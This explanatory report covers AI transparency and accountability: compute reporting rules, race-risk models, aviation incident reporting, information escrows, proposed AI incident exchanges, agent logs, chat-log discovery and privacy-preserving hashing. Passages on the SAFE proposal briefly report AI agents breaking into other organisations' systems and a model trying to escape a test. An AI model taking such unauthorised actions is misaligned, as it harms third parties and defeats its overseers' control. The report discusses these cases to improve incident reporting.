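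President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the quarterly rule. No binding federal reporting duty has replaced it. California's and New York's incident laws use a compute threshold to determine what they cover, but incident reports don't have to include the model's total training compute. Because the federal reports were confidential and the duty ended so soon, outsiders have almost no evidence of what officials learned from them.

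### The EU list that has not appeared

The EU's reporting duty is still in force. According to the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm, but the provider can try to rebut this presumption. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing a systemic risk.

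The notifications go to the AI Office, which has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If the forecast of 165 models is right and the unit doesn't grow, it will have about four models per staff member.

Nobody in the unit has an independent measurement to compare with the developer's figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on developers' own totals. None had a technical way to check those totals or find training runs that a developer had left out.

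The Act also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026. The European Commission's announcement that enforcement had started, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentioned a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of models.

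The Commission has also been reluctant to identify companies and models in other cases. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so it must have some idea who those providers are. But the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies it had contacted (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In September the Commission also declined to say which versions of AI models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

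A list of released models seems unlikely to reveal any trade secret. An entry would show that a model had probably passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which competitors can usually guess, but not by how much. The case for secrecy is stronger while a model is still in training, but the Commission could wait to list it until the day of its release.

Outsiders could check the list against their own estimates. If a researcher estimated that a model had used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and it wasn't on the list, they could ask why. The Commission would then have to explain whether the provider had failed to notify it, had won an exemption or had used less computing power than the researcher thought.

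Matching the list to products would take some care because the European Commission treats all versions a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, even if the provider sells them under different names. The Commission admits that outsiders may need unpublished details to tell whether a release is a new model.

### Estimates without a register

Epoch AI estimates training compute from public evidence. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI can use the 6 × P × D formula. Otherwise it looks for evidence of the number of chips and the length of the run, or compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI puts it at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These estimates can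 easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the methods work badly for unreleased models.

AI hardware is harder to hide than a training run because companies announce purchases, chipmakers report sales, and large data centres are visible from space. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI has also looked for deliberately hidden chips. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

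A rival government can presumably do at least as well, since it can add spies and better satellites to the same public evidence. It would therefore learn less from a published total than the worked example suggests. People without those resources, such as journalists, academics and officials in smaller countries, would gain most. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers could publish each model's training compute straight away because they already have the figures. By Bommasani and colleagues' test of whether competitors already know the information, a rounded total for a released model is probably safe to publish, but the dates and location of a run in progress are not.

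### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

So far the harm has been that one side gains an advantage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a harm that falls on everyone. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI:

- Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum.
- Each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The highest score wins.
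- The winner's care is also the chance that its AI is safe. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally.
- A team gets 1 point for winning safely and none after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, one is ahead by 0.2, and e is 1. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.6, the other team can choose slightly less than 0.4 and win. The leader can rule this out only by cutting its own care to 0.2. The other team could then win only by taking no care at all, which would guarantee a disaster. So the leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. More generally, the leader's care equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so close races between enemies are the most dangerous.

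Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information raises the risk. Solving the two-team version gives these average chances of disaster:

| Range of capability | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. No law can bring that about, because a developer knows roughly how good its own models are. A compute register could at most move the teams from the fourth column to the fifth, and whether that lowers the risk depends on the race. In the second row it does, because a team that learns it is far ahead has room to be careful. In the third row it raises the risk, because most strong teams assume they are well ahead and take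 full care until they discover a close rival.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also found that teams cut back on safety when they learn they are evenly matched, but compete less fiercely when they learn the gap between them is large.

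We can infer little from either result about a single compute report, which reveals only part of a team's capability. The models also leave out some important ways teams might respond. A company that learns it is behind might buy more chips, which would make a close race more likely. Or the teams might agree to slow down together, which would be hard without knowing something about each other's progress.

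### Inspections that could help an attacker

Any agreement to limit training would need verification. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that most possible arms deals fail over this requirement. Each side needs to see enough of the other's weapons to know that the other isn't cheating, but the same information can show where the weapons are and how to destroy them. A deal is possible only if each state can safely allow enough inspection to catch cheating. Sometimes they can't, even when both would prefer to have fewer weapons.

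Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991. It destroyed most of the weapons but kept obstructing the UN inspectors. They argue that inspections thorough enough to prove Iraq had disarmed would also have exposed Saddam Hussein's government to attack. Saddam had reason to fear this. American intelligence used the inspections to learn about his security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of the services' buildings.

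For AI, the amount of inspection needed depends heavily on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared proposals for international agreements and found bans starting at between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> operations. At the worked example's speed, a cheat would need about 320,000 chips for 90 days to exceed the higher limit. Satellites could probably find a cluster that size, which uses as much electricity as a city. Exceeding the lower limit in the same time would take only about 320 chips, which fit in one large room, so inspectors would need access to almost any data centre, including ones that hold military or commercial secrets. Better training methods make this worse, because governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover equally dangerous models. That is partly why backslashN called Anthropic's low figures bad news for such agreements.

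Secrecy also has risks, because a government that cannot see what a rival has may assume the worst. In early 1960, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. The supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election and helped justify a large American build-up. By September 1961, after the first satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25.

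Iraq is an even worse case. Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect his government, but this helped persuade the American government that Iraq still had the banned weapons. That belief was one of the main reasons for the 2003 invasion, which removed him from power.

The satellite photographs reduced American fears without giving anyone access to a Soviet base, though they showed where some of the missiles were. Compute totals could reassure governments in a similar way while revealing less, since a total doesn't have to include a location. But a government would have to believe its rival's figures, and they would reassure it only if the true numbers were lower than it had feared.

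## Aviation safety reports held by NASA

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, which holds the reports and removes the pilots' names before anyone else sees most of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system but has promised not to ask who filed.

Several groups want a system like NASA's for AI incidents. Others have tried stricter escrow, which keeps a report sealed until another report matches it.

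### Why the FAA gave the reports away

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. They told United, which warned its own pilots. NASA's *ASRS* explains that there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

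The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and waived penalties for most honest mistakes, but pilots still didn't trust it. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard blames the FAA's double role as collector of reports and enforcer of rules, since people hesitate to describe their errors to an authority that can punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead.

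The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA had made much the same promise a year earlier, but under the NASA system it did not have the reporters' names, so it could not easily break the promise.

### What happens to a report

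Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once flew into restricted airspace by mistake. Another radio call had blocked the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina describes reporting this to NASA in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Such a report goes through these steps, which come mainly from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. The pilot files online or by post. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and address.
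2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers or mechanics.
3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without the pilot's name to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA or an airport.
4. An analyst may phone the pilot with questions, but may not contact anybody else to check the story.
5. The analysts remove the names of people and companies. They send the date-stamped strip back to the pilot and delete NASA's copy of what was on it.
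6. After a final check, the report enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

The pilot can use the returned strip to prove to the FAA that they filed on time, and NASA keeps nothing that would identify the pilot to a court.

Only about 7% of reports reach the public database, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA keeps a broad classification of the rest. Destroying the originals protects pilots, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the analysts overlooked something important in the unpublished reports.

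### The protection and its exceptions

Pilots who file get two kinds of protection. The first covers the report itself, because FAA rules forbid the agency to use it, or anything learned from it, to punish anyone. The second applies if the FAA discovers the mistake in some other way, for example on radar. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

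- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of crimes and accidents lose both protections. NASA forwards them, with the names, to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA tells the pilot when it does this.

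The FAA made its waiver of penalties stricter in 1979. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thinks the original waiver was too generous to last and that the whole programme would have ended with it. Reynard also thinks a reporting system could succeed without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

### What two million reports achieved

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. The total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The reports are unusually frank. Reynard found that more than 70% of those from the first 19 years described human errors, and most of the people who filed them readily admitted their own.

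NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a report. No outside audit has confirmed this, but a pilot whose name had leaked would have had good reason to complain, and a known leak would probably have discouraged others from filing.

Many of the resulting fixes are small. In 2023, Los Angeles airport responded to an alert about confusing markings by promising to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 246 reports.

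NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to larger changes. One was the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. Another was crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other's decisions. These changes also had other causes, including crashes. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented.

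### The warnings about helicopters in Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Reporters then searched the ASRS database. *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* (Copp, Sisak and Kessler, 2025) describes nearly a dozen accounts of similar near misses found there. In 2013 an air traffic controller had called the airport's helicopter operation "an abomination". The television station KVIA counted 23 near-collisions between passenger planes and helicopters at the airport since 1988, ten of them in the previous 12 years.

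There were far more close encounters than the voluntary reports suggest. *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites FAA flight data showing 4,067 occasions between January 2018 and February 2025 when a plane and a helicopter came within 1,000 feet of each other near the airport, including 348 when they came within 500 feet. The figures measure different things, since pilots report what they notice and find alarming, while the flight data include every close pass. Still, someone who had read only the voluntary reports would have known about the danger but not how common it was. NASA warns that the reports are not a representative sample.

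The FAA had both kinds of record and still failed to act. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the FAA mostly reviewed encounters one at a time, looking for broken rules, and that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations among the causes of the collision. NASA can only pass on warnings from ASRS, because it has no authority to move a helicopter route.

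Removing identifying details makes the warnings harder to follow up. The public reports do not name the airline or flight, and they usually give the month and a six-hour period instead of the exact time. An investigator would struggle to match a report to a radar recording, and could not get the pilot's name from NASA once it had returned the pilot's identification strip.

### Europe's duty to report

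EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and other aviation workers to report the kinds of event it lists within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must also send the authority its first findings within 30 days and normally its final ones within three months. A voluntary channel covers less serious events.

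The regulation requires people to report and also protects them. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintended breach they learned of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers must not punish the person who reported. Neither protection covers deliberate misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

In Europe, authorities must keep names out of their databases. Regulators and accident investigators can read the reports in a shared European repository, and airlines and others can request relevant information. The public mostly gets yearly summaries, so it sees less than it does through NASA's ASRS.

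This arrangement should catch more events than a voluntary one, but the employer usually knows who filed the report. NASA points out that people may hold back when reporting inside their own company, and that companies may suppress information that makes them look bad.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the EU's mandatory AI incident reports. But aviation law mainly protects individuals, while the AI Act requires companies to report. It is easier to justify protecting an engineer who admits a mistake than excusing the company that employs them.

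### Reports that stay sealed until a second one arrives

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a system for people who are afraid to be the first to complain. An employee who accuses a powerful manager may not be believed, but two employees who independently make similar accusations support each other. An employee would deposit an accusation with a custodian, who would keep it sealed until a matching one arrived.

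Companies can have the same problem. Suppose AI companies A and B use the same supplier's software to connect their agents to customers' email. On 4 May, A finds that an agent working for one customer can sometimes see another customer's password. Its engineers suspect the supplier's software, but they may have set it up wrongly. If A publicly blames the supplier and is wrong, it will have alarmed its customers needlessly.

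Instead, A deposits a report with a custodian. The report has a label giving the product and type of fault, and a sealed description. A allows the custodian to open the report only if another company files one with the same label. B finds the fault on 20 June and files a report with that label. The custodian opens both reports, checks that they describe the same fault and tells A, B and the supplier, so neither company has to accuse the supplier alone.

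Waiting for a match left the supplier's other customers exposed for 47 days after A found the fault, and a match might never have come. If four other companies use the software and each has a 20% chance of finding and reporting the fault within a year, A has a 59% chance of a match that year (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>). If B is the only other user, the chance is 20%. Warnings about serious faults shouldn't depend on a match. For lesser faults, the custodian could warn the supplier after a fixed period without naming A.

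The supplier might also file a fake report to find out whether anyone had complained, so the custodian has to compare the sealed descriptions before telling either side about a match.

### How Callisto matches reports of sexual assault

Callisto, an American non-profit, put this idea into practice on university campuses in 2015. A student could write a dated account of a sexual assault and keep it private, send it to the university, or have Callisto send it only if another student named the same person.

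It is hard to match reports without letting the custodian read them. The custodian could compare hashes of the accused people's phone numbers, but it could also hash every possible phone number and find out who was accused. Adding random data before hashing would prevent this, but the two students would add different data, so their hashes would no longer match.

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a solution in which the student's computer and Callisto's servers jointly turn an identifier for the accused, such as a phone number, into a secret code. The servers never see the identifier, and the student's computer can't calculate the code without the servers' help. The same identifier always produces the same code, which defines a straight line. The point where the line crosses the vertical axis is the key that unlocks the reports.

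Each report contains one point on the line. For example, suppose the line is y = 3x + 7, so the key is 7. The first report contains the point (2, 13), which lies on countless lines and does not give away the key. When a second report arrives with the point (5, 22), there is only one line through both:

slope = (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3

key = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7

The real system uses numbers far too large to guess. After a match, a lawyer contacts each person separately and helps them decide what to do, including whether to contact each other.

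Callisto reported in 2018 that about 15% of the people who used matching had found a match. That is encouraging for a small service, though about 85% were still waiting. It also reported that survivors who visited its website were several times as likely to report to their university as those who did not. Callisto may not have caused that difference, because people who visit such a site may already be thinking about reporting. Callisto later stopped working through universities and opened a free version to people with American university email addresses.

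### Proposals for AI

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a voluntary AI incident hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Like NASA, NIST does research and does not punish companies. People who filed reports could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and might get fuller access to other reports in return. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. Congress considered related bills that year but did not pass them.

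The plan protects companies that report incidents less firmly than ASRS protects its reporters. Croxton and colleagues suggest that the hub might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which can both take companies to court. They also suggest that the hub take steps to "minimize retribution", but a company's lawyers would probably want a firmer promise.

The most developed recent proposal comes from industry. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose more than 120 members include Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example to learn from. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to:

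- report unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, leaks of confidential data and certain near misses, even if the AI system appeared to believe it was in a simulation;
- keep the prompts, agent logs and permissions involved;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days.

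| | ASRS | EU aviation rules | NIST hub (proposed) | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA | Usually the employer, then a national authority | Probably NIST | An exchange governed by industry and other groups |
| Duty to report | No | Yes | No | Yes, for members |
| Protection from penalties | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No firm promise | No |
| What the public sees | Selected reports without names | Mostly summaries | Some data, in less detail | Some early accounts and general advice |

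SAFE would accept near misses that California's law leaves out, and its rules on evidence would help investigators. Its weakness is the choice of custodian. Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina argues that a company should not decide alone whether the lessons from its failure are safe to publish, and that those lessons should be public by default.

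SAFE also offers companies no protection from penalties. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks, but usually as the victims. A company has more to lose by reporting that its own agent broke into somebody else's system.

Offering immunity might not be enough either. Justin Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would grant it to AI companies after that summer's incidents. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace has probably been seen on radar, so protection from a penalty is worth having. An AI company that believes nobody else knows about an incident gains much less from that protection. Voluntary reporting would therefore work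 better if victims or outside testers could also discover incidents.

AI companies' reports are harder to de-identify than pilots' reports. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, but so few companies train the largest AI models that readers may guess which one filed a report, as they may with California's yearly reports. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing written accounts with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain several reports. With so few companies, readers might learn little more from categories that broad than "a model escaped a test".

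A hub could do much better at hiding the identity of ordinary businesses that use AI. The invented hospital supplier is one of thousands of companies that might let an agent handle email, so a report without its name, its hospitals or the exact date would be hard to trace. Many of these businesses may also use the same faulty software, which makes a match in a sealed system more likely.

For the largest developers, protection would have to come mainly from limits on how officials could use a report. A law could bar regulators from using it as evidence but let them investigate with evidence they found elsewhere. The law could also copy the FAA's exceptions for accidents and deliberate violations. If it treated a break-in at another company as an accident, that summer's intrusions would get no protection. A developer could still safely report a model that tried to escape a test and failed.

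## Logs of what AI agents do

An AI agent's log records the instructions the agent received, the data it read, the tools it used and the approvals people gave it. Investigators need these details, but the same details can expose information about the agent's users, their employers and people who never used the system.

Usually only the companies that run an agent can read its log, though courts and regulators can sometimes demand it. Some engineers propose keeping the contents private and publishing only hashes of them, which would prevent a company from changing its log later without being detected.

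### What one refund leaves in a log

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds, and customer 4821 asks for $240 back. The log might contain these entries:

| Entry | Contents | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Approve refunds up to $200. Ask a supervisor about larger ones." | The shop, because a fraudster learns to ask for $199 |
| Customer's message | The blood-pressure monitor she bought for her father after his stroke arrived broken | The customer and her father |
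| Data read | Her address, her orders and three earlier refunds | The customer |
| Reasoning | Three refunds in a year might be a sign of fraud | The customer, who may be honest |
| Approval | A supervisor's name; request sent at 14:07:02, approved at 14:07:06 | The supervisor, who took four seconds |
| Tool call | An order to the payment company to refund $240, with a login token | The shop, because a thief could use the token to issue refunds |

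The father has never dealt with the shop and doesn't know that it has a record of his stroke.

Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to show how much freedom an agent had, both by design and in practice. For example, a shop's rules may require a supervisor to review large refunds, but a four-second approval suggests that nobody really reviewed the refund. The logs would also record what the agent wrote to its memory, which messages it exchanged with other agents, and whether it was using an employee's permissions or its own.

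Even a detailed log can be hard to read. It may show that an agent clicked a certain point on a web page without showing that the button there was labelled "approve".

### Who may read it

By default, the shop and the companies that supply its model and tools can each read the parts of the log they hold, as far as their contracts and privacy law allow. The customer can't open the log, but EU data-protection law lets her ask for a copy of the personal data the shop holds about her, which may include some of the entries.

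Article 21 of the EU's AI Act also lets national authorities obtain a provider's logs for a high-risk system by making a reasoned request, though they must keep the logs confidential. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. They would not cover the shop's agent, because handling refunds is not a high-risk use.

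The Act is vague about what a log must contain. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it doesn't require fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegated tasks. A provider could therefore keep its logs for the required six months without having recorded much that an investigator could use.

Other rules require longer storage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed format for agent logs, recommends keeping them for at least 12 months, which matches the payment-card industry's rule. It also recommends recording who reads the logs, so that a company could discover an employee browsing customers' conversations.

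### Twenty million chats for the New York Times

A lawsuit can open logs to readers that neither the company nor its users expected. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT, and other news companies and authors brought similar cases. The newspapers wanted to search ChatGPT's stored conversations to see how often it reproduced their articles. These were not full agent logs, but they raised the same conflict, because the people in them had no part in the dispute.

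In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* objects that the order covered chats users had chosen to delete. Deletion protects people partly because nobody can demand a conversation that no longer exists, and the order temporarily removed that protection.

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The newspapers later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample and proposed to search it for relevant conversations itself. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The newspapers' lawyers called OpenAI's privacy objection a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

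Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. She reasoned that even chats without newspaper text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. A set of only the matching chats would also have shown that copying happened but not how often. OpenAI (2025) appealed against this order and a second one requiring it to give the same chats to the authors who were suing.

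District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he rejected OpenAI's privacy argument and its proposal to search the chats itself. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI keeps (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)). OpenAI describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant.

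OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. It had used an AI tool to find private information and then added further layers of redaction. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI sent a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) complain that even this version hides some of the newspapers' names and web addresses, which makes it hard to search for their articles.

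In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they may show more copying. The two sides were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential meeting, Whitford and Rubenfeld report in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026), so the users would have had no say in those either.

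On 9 July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that:

- OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so;
- it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, some of them after Wang's order to preserve them;
- it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

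These are one side's claims, and much of the testimony behind them is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment (O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI maintains that it complied with the order to produce the sample. The court appears not to have ruled on the request for sanctions by early December. The larger question, whether the copying was fair use, was also undecided in early November (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

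### Identifying people without their names

The sample's main safeguard was de-identification, which OpenAI (2025) described to Wang as technically complicated. Deleting names and phone numbers is easier than removing the combinations of ordinary facts that can also identify people.

In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one user as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for gardeners in her town and for people who shared her surname.

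*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) studied film ratings that Netflix had published without its subscribers' names. It found that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of the subscribers, even if two were wrong. Someone who knew a few of a colleague's ratings, and roughly when they were made, could therefore find everything else the colleague had rated.

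The Netflix attack needed tidy tables of films and dates. Language models can work from ordinary writing, and they need much less human effort:

- Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for details such as their location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.
- Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. A model with web search linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular published works, and so to their authors.
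- Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match users of the discussion site Hacker News with their LinkedIn profiles. Their system found up to 68% of the matches while being right about nine in ten of the people it named. The best older method found almost none.

The last result may overstate the danger to people who take care to hide who they are. To check their answers, the researchers needed users who had linked the two accounts themselves, and those users may also have revealed more about themselves in their comments.

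The risk also depends on how much of one person's writing a reader can see together. OpenAI's sample contained at most about 0.2% of its stored conversations. If OpenAI chose them at random, someone with 500 chats would have at most one in the sample on average. The shop's log would be riskier in this respect because it keeps all of a customer's dealings under one number.

Language models can also help protect privacy. Staab and colleagues later had one model guess personal details from a text while another rewrote the text to prevent those guesses, and this protected people better than standard tools. But a rewritten log is poor evidence, because an investigator needs the exact words that misled an agent, and the hash of a rewritten entry won't match the original's.

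### Publishing a hash instead of the log

The shop could keep its log private and publish only a hash of each entry, signed with its digital key. The signature would prevent the shop from later denying that it published the hash.

A plain hash would not keep the entry secret, however. Suppose the shop publishes the hash of this text:

refund approved for customer 4821

The shop's customer numbers run from 0000 to 9999. An outsider who knows or guesses the wording can find the customer as follows:

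1. Calculate the hash of "refund approved for customer 0000" and compare it with the published hash.
2. Do the same for 0001, 0002 and so on.
3. Stop at 4821, where the two hashes match.

An outsider can work out what an entry contains without reversing its hash, by hashing every plausible version of the entry until one matches. An ordinary laptop can calculate more than a million such hashes a second, so it would need about a hundredth of a second to try all 10,000 customer numbers. Longer customer numbers would not help much, because trying a billion of them would take only about 17 minutes.

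The remedy is a salt, a secret random value that the shop joins to the entry before hashing it:

hash = H(salt + "refund approved for customer 4821")

Here H is the hash function and + means joining the two pieces. A salt of 128 random bits has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. The outsider now has to guess the salt as well as the customer number. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every salt for one customer would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years.

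Each entry needs its own salt. If the shop used the same salt for every entry, an auditor who received it to check one refund could use it to guess all the other entries. Two identical entries would also have identical hashes, so outsiders could see that the same thing had happened twice.

### Showing one entry to an auditor

Suppose customer 4821 complains in June that the refund she was promised in March never arrived. The shop gives an auditor the text of the entry and its salt, and the auditor checks them against the hash published in March. The auditor learns nothing about the other customers, whose salts remain secret.

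The shop could also hash each field separately, with a different salt for the customer, the amount, the supervisor and the time. It could then show a labour inspector the approval times without the customers' names, and a tax inspector the amounts without the supervisors' names. This solves part of the problem with redaction, because the visible fields still match their published hashes.

The auditor should choose which entries to open, because the shop could open only the good ones. If 1% of the entries show a broken rule and the auditor picks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The shop could refuse to open an entry or claim to have lost the salt, but the auditor would know something was missing.

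Salts also make deletion possible. If the customer asks the shop to erase her data, the shop can destroy the text and the salt and leave the hash in the public list, where nobody can connect it with her any more. But the shop could destroy inconvenient evidence in the same way, so a regulator might require it to keep the text and salt for a minimum period.

### What outsiders learn from timing and volume

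Even salted hashes reveal when the shop adds entries and how many. If it normally publishes 200 a day but publishes 1,900 one day, a competitor can guess that a product has failed. Someone who knows that a neighbour complained at 14:05 might connect her with the hash that appeared at 14:07.

The shop can reduce this leakage by publishing once a day. It would combine the day's hashes in a Merkle tree, as certificate logs do, and publish only the hash at the top. An auditor could still guess the volume from the length of a proof, since a proof needs eight hashes in a tree of 200 entries and eleven in a tree of 1,900. The shop can hide this by adding dummy entries until every day's tree is the same size.

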